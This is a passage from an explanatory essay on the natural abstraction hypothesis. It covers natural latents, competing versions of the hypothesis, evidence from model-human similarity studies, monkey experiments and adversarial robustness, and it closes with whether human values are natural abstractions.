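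Wentworth and Lorell calculate how redundant the majority is when every coin bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Seeing the second batch reduces the average uncertainty about the first batch's majority from 1 bit to 0.058 bits. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to 0.5, for which the majority can easily change between batches.

The coin's bias is only approximately natural, because no batch determines it exactly. Rounding it to the nearest tenth makes it easier to recover, since more than 99.9% of batches would then give 0.7. But the rounded value no longer mediates perfectly, because coins with biases of 0.66 and 0.74 produce noticeably different batches.

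Redundancy also depends on how the observations are divided. It would fail if each flip counted as a separate set, because a single flip gives very little information about the bias. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium, a standard example of a natural latent, can likewise be estimated from one chunk of the gas only if the chunk contains enough molecules. Given the temperature, the detailed states of separate chunks are approximately independent.

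Many related quantities have no natural latent. For example, two sisters' heights are correlated because the sisters share genes and an upbringing, but those shared causes can't be inferred with any precision from either height alone.

### What the translation theorem guarantees

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latent variables, both of which mediate between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses. Because Bob's latent mediates, it must contain all the information X₁ and X₂ share. That includes Alice's latent, since it can be computed from either X₁ or X₂ alone.

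The converse also holds. Bob could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his latent, since each mediates trivially. Alice's latent is a function of either choice only if it can be determined from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Natural latents are therefore the only ones Alice can be sure of translating. If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent determines the other, and they differ only in how the agents represent them.

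In the coin example, Alice might keep track of the bias while Bob memorises the first batch. Bob can estimate the bias from what he memorised, so Alice can explain her concept to him even though he has never represented it separately.

The most demanding assumption is that both agents predict the same distribution. They need to agree only about the observations in question, so they could translate "bias" even if they disagreed about the weather. But a small model and a large one usually make different predictions, as do a model and a person. The proof allows for small errors in mediation and redundancy, but assumes agreement on the observations. It also assumes that the agents divide the observations in the same way, and that Bob's latent explains all the connection between the two parts.

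Even with these assumptions, the theorem guarantees less than human-model alignment. It ensures that Bob's latent contains the information behind Alice's concept, but extracting it may require a function far too complicated for a linear probe. The theorem also doesn't determine how much weight either agent gives the concept, so two agents could meet all its conditions and still choose different items in an odd-one-out task.

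Wentworth and Lorell also give informal reasons why many learners might favour natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that mediates, so it should suit a system that can pass only limited information between parts of its processing. It is also the largest summary that each set of observations reveals, so it should suit a system with unreliable inputs.

These arguments are not part of the proof. The one about limited capacity implies that a larger model, which has more room, should be under less pressure to keep only the smallest summary. Greater size would then favour natural latents only if something else, such as more varied data, made compact summaries worthwhile.

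### Unique, useful and convergent abstractions

A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguishes a "unique" version of the hypothesis from a "useful" one. In the unique version, each phenomenon has one natural description, which both people and AI models will arrive at. In the useful version, several descriptions predict well, but few enough that a capable model will probably have the human one among its own. The commenter sees competing schools in science as evidence against the unique version, but considers the useful version good enough for many purposes if researchers can find the human concepts inside the model.

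Wentworth's position lies between the two. In the same discussion, he accepts that a mind's experience and values influence which concepts it uses. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, and an alien that doesn't care about Earth's surface may have no concept of trees. But he expects the set of available concepts to be the same for everyone and approximately discrete, so that no natural concept is almost, but not quite, the same as "tree". This would explain how people can learn what someone else means by a word from a few examples.

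Another commenter objected that concepts should change gradually as goals, senses or training change. Wentworth replied by comparing concepts to clusters of points on a graph. Different methods may draw the edges slightly differently, and may find two, three or six clusters, but they won't find a continuous range of groupings in between.

The convergent abstraction hypothesis, from May 2026, attributes agreement on concepts to similar data and similar pressures on the learners. By analogy, sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins evolved similar shapes because they all had to swim fast, but they also all had a spine. Squid hunt in the same water but have no spine, and they look very different. On this view, models and people can agree on many concepts, but the agreement may break down when the architecture, objective or data changes. Natural latents would then explain some of the convergence, but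 not necessarily all.

Image classifiers show what such fragility could look like. A classifier and a person will both label a photograph of an apple correctly, but a change to the pixels that people barely notice can make the classifier label it a toaster with high confidence. The classifier's concept of an apple matches the human one on ordinary photographs but diverges on other images. Classifiers that process each picture at several resolutions at once are much harder to fool, and the changes that still fool them make more sense to people. One such change turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and adding spikes. Whether a model has a human-like concept of an elephant may therefore depend on its architecture as well as on what elephants are like.

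### What each version predicts as capability grows

If the unique version is true, agreement should rise steadily as models get better at describing the world, then stay near the noise ceiling. Linear-probe scores should rise at least to the extent that the concepts are linearly recoverable. Zero-shot scores should rise too, but only if nature also fixes how much each concept matters, which is a further claim. If concepts are discrete, as Wentworth expects, a model might acquire each one fairly suddenly, though an average over hundreds of concepts would still look smooth.

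The useful version predicts different results for the two scores. Suppose the world has 200 useful summaries, people use 60 of them, and each model learns a random selection.

| Summaries the model has learned | Human ones among them | Share of the human concepts | Share of the model's own summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 25% | 30% |
| 100 | 30 | 50% | 30% |
| 200 | 60 | 100% | 30% |

A linear probe can be used to find human concepts in the model, so its score should rise with the third column and then level off once the model has them all. A zero-shot score also depends on everything else the model represents, so it should stay flat, more like the last column. It could fall if people and models both learn the most useful summaries first, because all 50 of the smallest model's summaries would then be human ones, compared with only 60 of the largest model's 200.

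Under the convergent version, agreement has no fixed relationship to capability. If larger models learn from the same data with the same objective, agreement should level off at a point that depends on both. Changing either could raise or lower agreement, whatever the model's size. Agreement should also be higher on ordinary inputs than on ones designed to expose differences.

Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, has drawn another curve, showing how easy models are to understand as they become stronger. In his picture, a simple model such as a linear regression is easy to understand. A somewhat stronger model is harder to understand because it lacks the capacity to express the concepts it needs and relies on confused versions of them. Near human level, a model's concepts become clear, and beyond that they become increasingly alien. The recovery near human level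 fits at least a weak form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, but if a very strong form were true, there would be no second decline.

However, Olah's curve concerns interpretability, or how easily people can understand a model, which is different from how closely its representations match human similarity judgments. The orthogonal code for cats, dogs, cars and lorries is perfectly interpretable because each number stands for one kind of thing, but it represents a cat as no more similar to a dog than to a lorry. Rotating the clustered code would preserve all its human-like similarities but make the individual numbers hard to interpret.

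| Version | Source of agreement | Expected trend as capability grows |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | One natural set of concepts | Steady rise towards the noise ceiling |
| Useful | A limited number of good summaries, with the human ones among them | Probed scores rise and level off; zero-shot scores may stay flat or fall |
| Convergent | Similar data and pressures | Levels off at a height set by data and objective, and may drop if they change |
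| Olah's curve | Enough capacity to express clear concepts | Interpretability falls, recovers near human level and falls again |

The curves are hard to tell apart over a limited range. A plateau could be the end of the rise expected under the useful version, or a limit set by the data. Either a rise or a fall could fit Olah's curve, depending on how capable the models are, so testing it requires deciding beforehand where the models lie on the curve.

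### Do concepts depend on the learner?

Critics argue that similar learners form similar concepts mainly because of what the learners have in common. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", even though the world contains blue things. A learner's memory limits and goals can also affect which concepts it forms.

The game has a grid of six by six pixels, each black or white, and the player can change their colours. One player earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. With unlimited memory, its program could have 72 rules, one for each pixel in each colour. If the program has to be short, it needs only four rules if it uses the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". A second player, with the same view and limits, earns points for a white rim and a black middle, and would form the concepts "rim" and "middle" instead. If the hypothesis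 covers only learners with the same senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical learners form identical concepts.

Defenders reply that capable learners depend less on such details. If both players share one board, each has to predict the other, so both have a reason to learn all four regions. People who are both deaf and blind can learn the concepts other people use, and some have learned to understand speech by feeling a speaker's face. The hypothesis can also hold if other concepts would work, as long as they require far more data or computation.

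The game is also an unusual world because, if the colours start out random, you can't learn anything about one part of the board from another. This leaves no shared information for a natural latent to summarise. The players' goals determine their concepts because the world has no structure that would otherwise shape them. Animals and trees do have such structure, and seeing one part of a cat tells you a lot about the rest.

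The replies show that learners with different goals can still share concepts, but according to the same replies, goals affect which concepts a learner uses. This is a serious limitation for similarity judgments, because they depend on how much weight each concept gets.

Differences between cultures raise the same problem. Traditional Polynesian navigators sailing between two islands imagined a third and tracked its position against the stars. Some anthropologists mistook it for a place to stop in an emergency, although the island might not exist. Wentworth could answer that the two groups had chosen different concepts from the same set. But this answer is persuasive only if someone can say in advance what the set contains, because otherwise any new concept could be counted as part of it.

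A more limited objection, also from the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is that the concept "tree" plausibly depends mostly on trees, whereas "justice" may also depend on human social instincts, which have a long and accidental evolutionary history. Even a natural summary may be too large for a mind to hold, in which case what the mind leaves out will depend on its goals.

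Some concepts also fit the redundancy condition badly. It is impossible to tell from a rug, a sweater or a bottle alone that there are three things on the floor, or from one circle that it belongs to a pair of identical shapes. One could treat whole groups of objects as the observations, but the result would again depend on how someone divides up the world.

### Choices in physics and in training data

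Even the examples from physics involve such choices. To calculate the entropy of a gas, physicists divide its possible states into small cells and count them, and a different division gives a different value. Critics conclude that the large-scale quantities may also depend on the observer's choices. They add that physical theories often fit together only approximately. For example, "mass" has a similar but not identical role in Newton's theory and in Einstein's, so a concept may change when a better theory replaces an old one.

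But the definition of a natural latent doesn't require anyone to count cells, and chunks of gas of many different sizes reveal the same temperature. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also allows scientific theories to differ, as long as they predict the relevant observations equally well, though it still requires an agreed way of dividing those observations. Defenders reply that nearby things interact more than distant ones, so the world itself favours divisions into local regions. However, physicists also describe groups of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which isn't a local description, so locality may not always determine which division to use.

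A reader of *Natural Latents*, a post on the ideas behind the later paper of the same name, found thermodynamics a more convincing example than everyday ones such as dogs. Thermodynamics began with puzzling observations about heat and arrived at its concepts later, while starting from dogs means assuming the concept that the argument is meant to explain.

Training data pose a more direct problem for claims about AI models. Labels and captions reflect human choices, and so do the pictures, because people choose what to photograph and cameras mostly record the wavelengths that human eyes can see. Models that learn from such data may converge on concepts that describe the world as people encounter it. A model trained only on protein folding or simulations of quantum physics might form concepts with no everyday human counterpart.

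Defenders can reply that a capable system trained on all these sources together would have to find the structure they share. Critics answer that people would still have designed the instruments and chosen the measurements, and that concepts suited to atoms may not combine neatly with those suited to cats. These objections don't show that human concepts are arbitrary, since people also learned them from the world.

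## Whether the trends support the natural abstraction hypothesis

An argument from the trends to the natural abstraction hypothesis needs four premises:

1. If human concepts are natural, better predictors of the world should share more of them.
2. Larger models, and models with higher benchmark scores, are better predictors of the world.
3. Alignment scores detect shared concepts.
4. Models don't agree with people merely because people made the training data.

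Premises 1 to 3 together predict that alignment rises with scale and capability. Without premise 4, such a rise could reflect the training data rather than the world.

### Do better predictors share more human concepts?

A system that predicts no better than a person may well need similar concepts, but one that predicts better might do so by using regularities that people never noticed. In Olah's curve, concepts become alien beyond human level for much the same reason. Premise 1 might therefore hold only up to human competence. By 2022, the best classifiers had already passed that level on ImageNet by some metrics.

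Ordinary photographs seem to contain patterns that people miss. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* describes a set of training pictures altered so that the only patterns still correlated with the labels were ones people don't notice. Classifiers with different architectures did well on ordinary test pictures after training on this set. Using such patterns can therefore make a classifier more accurate but less like a person.

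However, learning new regularities doesn't require losing the old ones. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of general relativity, which reduces to Newtonian gravity under the right conditions, so a physicist who uses the newer theory can still recover the older quantities. Their theorem guarantees that natural concepts can be translated in this way between two agents, provided that both make the same predictions about the observations in question. A more capable model should then keep human concepts wherever people already predict as well as it does, but the guarantee doesn't cover cases where the model predicts better. Wentworth expects that people could use even an AI's unfamiliar concepts, until AI hardware becomes so large that some concepts no longer fit in a human brain.

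This leaves a narrower version of premise 1. Researchers should still be able to recover human concepts from models beyond human level, but those concepts may make up a shrinking share of what the models represent.

### Do scale and accuracy measure prediction of the world?

ImageNet accuracy measures how well a model predicts one of 1,000 labels. If all the labels are equally common, each one carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information. An uncompressed colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels takes up

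224 × 224 × 3 × 8 ≈ 1.2 million bits

Much of the information in images is redundant, since neighbouring pixels are usually alike. Even so, a network can predict every label correctly while ignoring most of what the images show, including how the categories relate to one another.

The choice of labels can also determine whether a network learns a human-like concept. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, a ResNet-18 trained to recognise objects grouped colours in its final layer into categories similar to people's, but a ResNet-18 trained to tell man-made scenes from natural ones did not. The second network's representation of colour didn't even follow the order of the hues. Accuracy on either task wouldn't have revealed this difference.

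Parameter count is an even less direct measure. A larger network trained on the same modest set of labeled pictures may only fit the labels more closely. This seems to have happened with the ImageNet transformers, which matched people less well as their size increased.

Broader measures come closer to what premise 2 requires. Huh and colleagues found that image models that do well on many different tasks are more alike, while Mahner and colleagues found no such link with ImageNet accuracy. Predicting the next word across varied text also draws on knowledge of many subjects, although people wrote the text that the model learns to predict.

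The lack of a trend among the 78 image models is therefore only weak evidence against the hypothesis. It shows that models that predict labels better need not have more human-like similarities, but the hypothesis is about models that predict the world better. Among the networks trained by Gokce and Schrimpf, confusions were more human-like in the more accurate networks, but this is also only weak support for the hypothesis if ImageNet accuracy is a poor measure of world prediction.

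### Does a low score mean that the concepts are missing?

The hypothesis is about which summaries of the world a learner has. Raw similarity also depends on how the learner encodes those summaries and how much weight each one gets. For example, two models could both store exactly how often each of three coins lands on heads, one as the probability p and the other as the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

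| Coin | Probability of heads | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| C | 0.99 | 4.60 |

In the first model, B is closer to C (a distance of 0.09) than to A (0.20), so A is the odd one out. In the second, B is closer to A (1.35) than to C (2.40), so C is the odd one out. Yet anyone who knows an item's value in one model can calculate its value in the other. The two encodings therefore count as the same concept under the definition of a natural latent, which refers only to probabilities and remaining uncertainty, even though the models give different answers on the odd-one-out task.

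Linear recoverability is a fairer test of the hypothesis than zero-shot accuracy. Brain studies also show how much the weighting of features matters. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) compares networks trained on ImageNet with activity in the human inferior temporal cortex. Fitting the weights of the networks' features improved the match by 124%. According to the paper, this suggests that training on ImageNet doesn't readily produce the brain's balance of features. Once trained and fitted, all the architectures matched the brain activity equally well.

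A supporter of the hypothesis could conclude that every network had learned the relevant features and differed only in their proportions, but a flexible fit can also make quite different models look equally good, as it did in simulations by Avitan and Golan. Untrained networks are a useful check because their scores can't come from learned concepts. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, the trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variation than the untrained ones, so training improved the predictions beyond what the networks' built-in structure provided.

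A linear test can also be too strict. No linear map turns probabilities into log odds, so a linear probe could miss a concept that is fully present. Allowing any function would make the test trivial, since even raw pixels would pass it. The hypothesis includes no limit on how complicated the readout may be, so researchers have to choose one, and the answer may depend on their choice.

### Do models inherit human concepts from their data?

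Even a model trained without labels, captions or other text depends on photographers, who decide what to photograph and usually put the subject in the middle of the frame. According to Raugel and colleagues, DINOv3's human-centred training pictures came from public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet. The developers also selected 1.7 billion pictures from a pool of about 17 billion.

Inheritance doesn't make agreement meaningless, because people's choices partly follow the world. People probably have a word for cats, and take pictures of whole cats, because a cat moves and behaves as a unit. But when a model learns from those pictures, its agreement with people can't show how much came from cats and how much from the people who named and photographed them. Some tests remove part of the human influence:

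| Test | Influence removed | Influence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised training on web photographs | Labels and captions | Choice and framing of subjects |
| Self-supervised training on satellite or cell images | Labels, everyday subjects and viewpoints | Choice of instruments and what to record |
| Self-supervised training on video from a child's head camera | Labels and deliberate framing | A human viewpoint in a human environment |
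| Experiments with monkeys | Human language and culture | Shared ancestry, and rules chosen by the experimenters |

The models that Raugel and colleagues trained on satellite and cell images partly matched the brain's early visual areas. They take this to mean that simple visual statistics, shared by very different environments, are enough to produce early visual representations. This supports the natural abstraction hypothesis for simple visual features. It is much weaker evidence for concepts like "cat" or "chair", because a model can't learn about chairs from pictures of cells, and the test used brain recordings rather than similarity judgments.

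*Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) used head-camera video from three children aged between 6 and 32 months. Each model learned from about 150 to 200 hours of one child's unlabelled video, which showed everyday objects that nobody had arranged for a photograph. Linear readouts trained with category labels could then distinguish common categories in the child's surroundings from the model's representations. The models had therefore learned features that separate human categories without using labels for them.

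Training on video may also help. In *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained video models on recordings from one child's perspective. These models learned more accurate and more robust representations of objects than image models trained on the same data. This fits the idea that image classifiers rely on texture partly because they are trained only on still images. But the recordings still reflect human choices, because the child looked at what interested them in a home full of objects that people designed. A model's ability to distinguish cats from chairs also doesn't show that it relates them to other things as people do.

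Monkeys offer a different kind of test because they don't learn from captions or labelled photographs. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques* compared how hard macaques, marmosets and people found it to recognise objects in the same images. The pattern of difficulty correlated at 0.77 between macaques and people, and at 0.73 between marmosets and people. Two sets of human results correlated at 0.90.

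Recognising an object is still easier than forming a human category. *How monkeys carve up the visual world* (Wang, 2026) explains how to tell which category an animal has formed. If the experimenter rewards a monkey for putting a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other, the monkey may have learned "bird or fish" or "flies or swims". The experimenter can find out which by seeing where the monkey puts a penguin, a bird that swims.

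Wang describes experiments on this principle by Gouki Okazawa's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Three monkeys completed about 315,000 trials. Within two to three days, they learned common categories (animate or inanimate, indoor or outdoor, large or small) and applied them to new pictures, including kinds of object they hadn't seen in training. When the experimenters divided the objects at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and generalised poorly, so the feedback alone can't explain their success. They also failed to generalise the difference between Eastern and Western cultural objects, although people did this well. Across all the tasks, the monkeys behaved most like networks trained only on images, while people behaved most like networks trained on images and language.

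We would expect roughly this result if "animate" is a natural category and "Western" depends on culture. But the monkeys may have separated animals from objects by visual patterns, without any concept of being alive. They also share much of their visual system with people, so their agreement with us could come from common ancestry instead of the structure of the world. Networks trained only on images don't share that ancestry, but they learn from pictures that people took. A category that appears in people, monkeys and such networks is therefore stronger evidence that the category is natural than one that appears in only two of them.

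Colour shows why it is worth comparing each concept separately. In *The origin of color categories*, Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested macaques, whose eyes and brains encode colour as ours do, and found that they have no shared colour categories. One monkey had a private category, which suggests that the ability to form categories is innate, but the researchers conclude that people need something like language to share them. Yet the ResNet-18 trained to classify objects formed human-like colour categories without being taught any colour words. Such categories may be useful for sorting things into many named kinds, or the labelled photographs may have passed on human distinctions indirectly. The network's agreement with people doesn't settle which explanation is right, and the monkeys' lack of agreement makes it less likely that colour categories are summaries any good visual system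 would find.

### Do flat trends count against the hypothesis?

If alignment doesn't rise with size, the hypothesis or at least one of premises 1 to 3 must be false, but we can't tell which from the trend alone. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, premise 2 is an obvious candidate to be false. For zero-shot scores, premise 3 is also an obvious candidate.

A flat zero-shot trend counts more against the unique version of the hypothesis, which holds that each phenomenon has one natural description, than against the useful or convergent versions. Suppose a flat trend has a 10% chance of occurring if the unique version is true and a 60% chance if either of the others is. Seeing one should then reduce the odds of the unique version relative to each of the others by a factor of six, without changing the odds between those two. These percentages are invented, but similar ones would have the same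 effect. The unique version could still be true despite a flat zero-shot trend if it makes no claim about how much weight each concept gets.

Dependence on the training objective is a more serious difficulty for the hypothesis, and again it matters whether the objective changes which concepts a model has or only how it arranges them. In Park's experiments, networks trained on different tasks arranged the same cities in very different ways, but a linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from most of the networks. The useful version of the hypothesis allows for this. It would be in doubt if no reasonable readout could find a concept such as "animal" in broadly capable models. The convergent version predicts that agreement will depend on the objective, so these results fit it most easily. They don't prove it, because even if the world has many natural summaries, some learners' tasks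 may require only a few of them.

Supporters of the hypothesis can explain away a contrary result by saying afterwards that the concept was not a natural one. For example, image models represent royal objects poorly, and a supporter can reply that royalty is a human institution, not a natural category. This reply is reasonable only if supporters list the natural concepts before seeing the results. The monkey experiments suggest that one way to make the list is to start with the categories that monkeys generalise without language.

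### Agreement that breaks under optimisation

Similarity tests use ordinary pictures of everyday objects. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, point out that distinguishing agreement in most cases from agreement in all cases requires actively searching for disagreements. An attacker searches for them by changing a picture's pixels until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer.

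A small colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. In a standard test, the attacker can raise or lower each number by up to 8, which gives up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, versions of the picture. A model and a person could agree on all but a tiny fraction of these versions and still disagree on far more than the attacker needs.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspect that the mismatch arises because classifiers learn from fixed pictures, whereas people see an object from many distances and angles with constantly moving eyes. They therefore gave a network each picture at four resolutions at once (32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across), with random noise, shifts and changes of colour. An attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car usually leaves the earlier layers still classifying it as a dog, so they also combined the answers from several layers, using a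 rule that limits the influence of any single one. Under a standard set of attacks, the network still labelled about 72% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 48% of CIFAR-100 pictures correctly. The changes needed to make it mislabel a picture often looked meaningful to people, as with the elephant that became a dinosaur.

Later tests showed that the network was far easier to fool than it had seemed. This weakens what would otherwise be impressive evidence that one change to the input can give a model much more human-like concepts. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the same kind of network with the published code. Its accuracy fell from 62% under the standard attacks to 11% under stronger ones on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

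The original attacks had failed because the network's randomness and its rule for combining layers hid which pixel changes would work. Zhang and colleagues designed their attacks on a copy of the network that took a simple average of the layers, averaged over many random versions of each picture, and then used the resulting pictures against the original network. (An early version of their own test had a bug that allowed changes ten times too large. Fort found it, and the figures above come from the corrected version.)

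Some of the successful changes looked meaningful, such as one that made a cat more like a dog, but others did not. Networks that resist attacks often produce meaningful changes, but Zhang and colleagues stress that producing meaningful changes doesn't mean a network resists attacks. They still consider the method useful for visualising what a network has learned and for generating pictures. Their results show that changing how a network receives its input can make some of its features easier for people to recognise, but not that the network draws the boundary between a cat and a dog where people do.

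Attacks also transfer much better between networks than from networks to people, according to Fort and Lakshminarayanan. Networks must therefore share some features that people lack, which is a clear case of models converging with each other but not with people.

Disagreements about deliberately altered pictures don't refute the natural abstraction hypothesis in the form that Wentworth and Lorell prove, because their error terms are averages over the observations that the agents expect. Such a picture is extremely improbable, so a disagreement about it adds almost nothing to the average. Two concepts can therefore be nearly identical by their definition and still differ on inputs chosen to expose the difference. The convergent version of the hypothesis predicts such failures more directly. Agreement on average isn't enough for anyone who wants to use a model's concept as a target, for example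 by asking a system to produce whatever scores highest as "healthy".

### From objects to human values

Some of the interest in the hypothesis comes from the hope that AI models will learn what people value as readily as they learn what a tree is. Wentworth thinks the things people value are likely natural abstractions, and in one discussion he put the probability that both this claim and the hypothesis are true at 85% or more. He is undecided about whether human values themselves are natural abstractions.

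A person who values forests cares about actual forests, not just about seeing trees. An AI model can only represent that preference correctly if its concept of a forest refers to roughly the same thing as the person's. Studies of object concepts help test whether it does. But a model could have accurate concepts of forests and houses without representing how much forest people would give up for more houses. Similarity studies give no reason to expect models to learn such trade-offs automatically. Even for household objects and animals, models often have the features people use but weight them differently.

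"Human values are natural" can mean two things. It could mean that many civilisations would arrive at the same values independently, as they would probably all arrive at the concept of a sphere. Or it could mean that any system that studies people will form a concept of what people want, much as aliens who met us would learn the shape of a human body, although they would never have thought of it on their own. The second claim is far more plausible, because knowing what people want helps to predict what they do. But having the concept would not give a system a motive to act on it, just as people understand both selfishness and altruism without being wholly selfish or wholly altruistic.

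Wentworth thinks niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural than human values as a whole, though perhaps only in a world made up mostly of human minds. Human moral instincts probably evolved in social primates that lived in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. Intelligent creatures with a more ant-like social life might have no close equivalent. He also thinks the main kind of argument against human values being natural is that values differ between distant cultures.

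The values that are easiest for a model to represent may also not be the ones people would want it to follow. *contra steiner on too many natural abstractions* argues that naturalness comes in degrees, and guesses that the most natural concept in this area is a simpler summary of "ideal values", the values that fully informed people would be happy for a powerful system to pursue. A nearby concept such as "what people say they value" could also fit human feedback better than the values themselves, because that feedback consists of what people say. The stated values and the actual ones would agree on most ordinary questions, but a system that optimised hard for one could find the cases where they differ.
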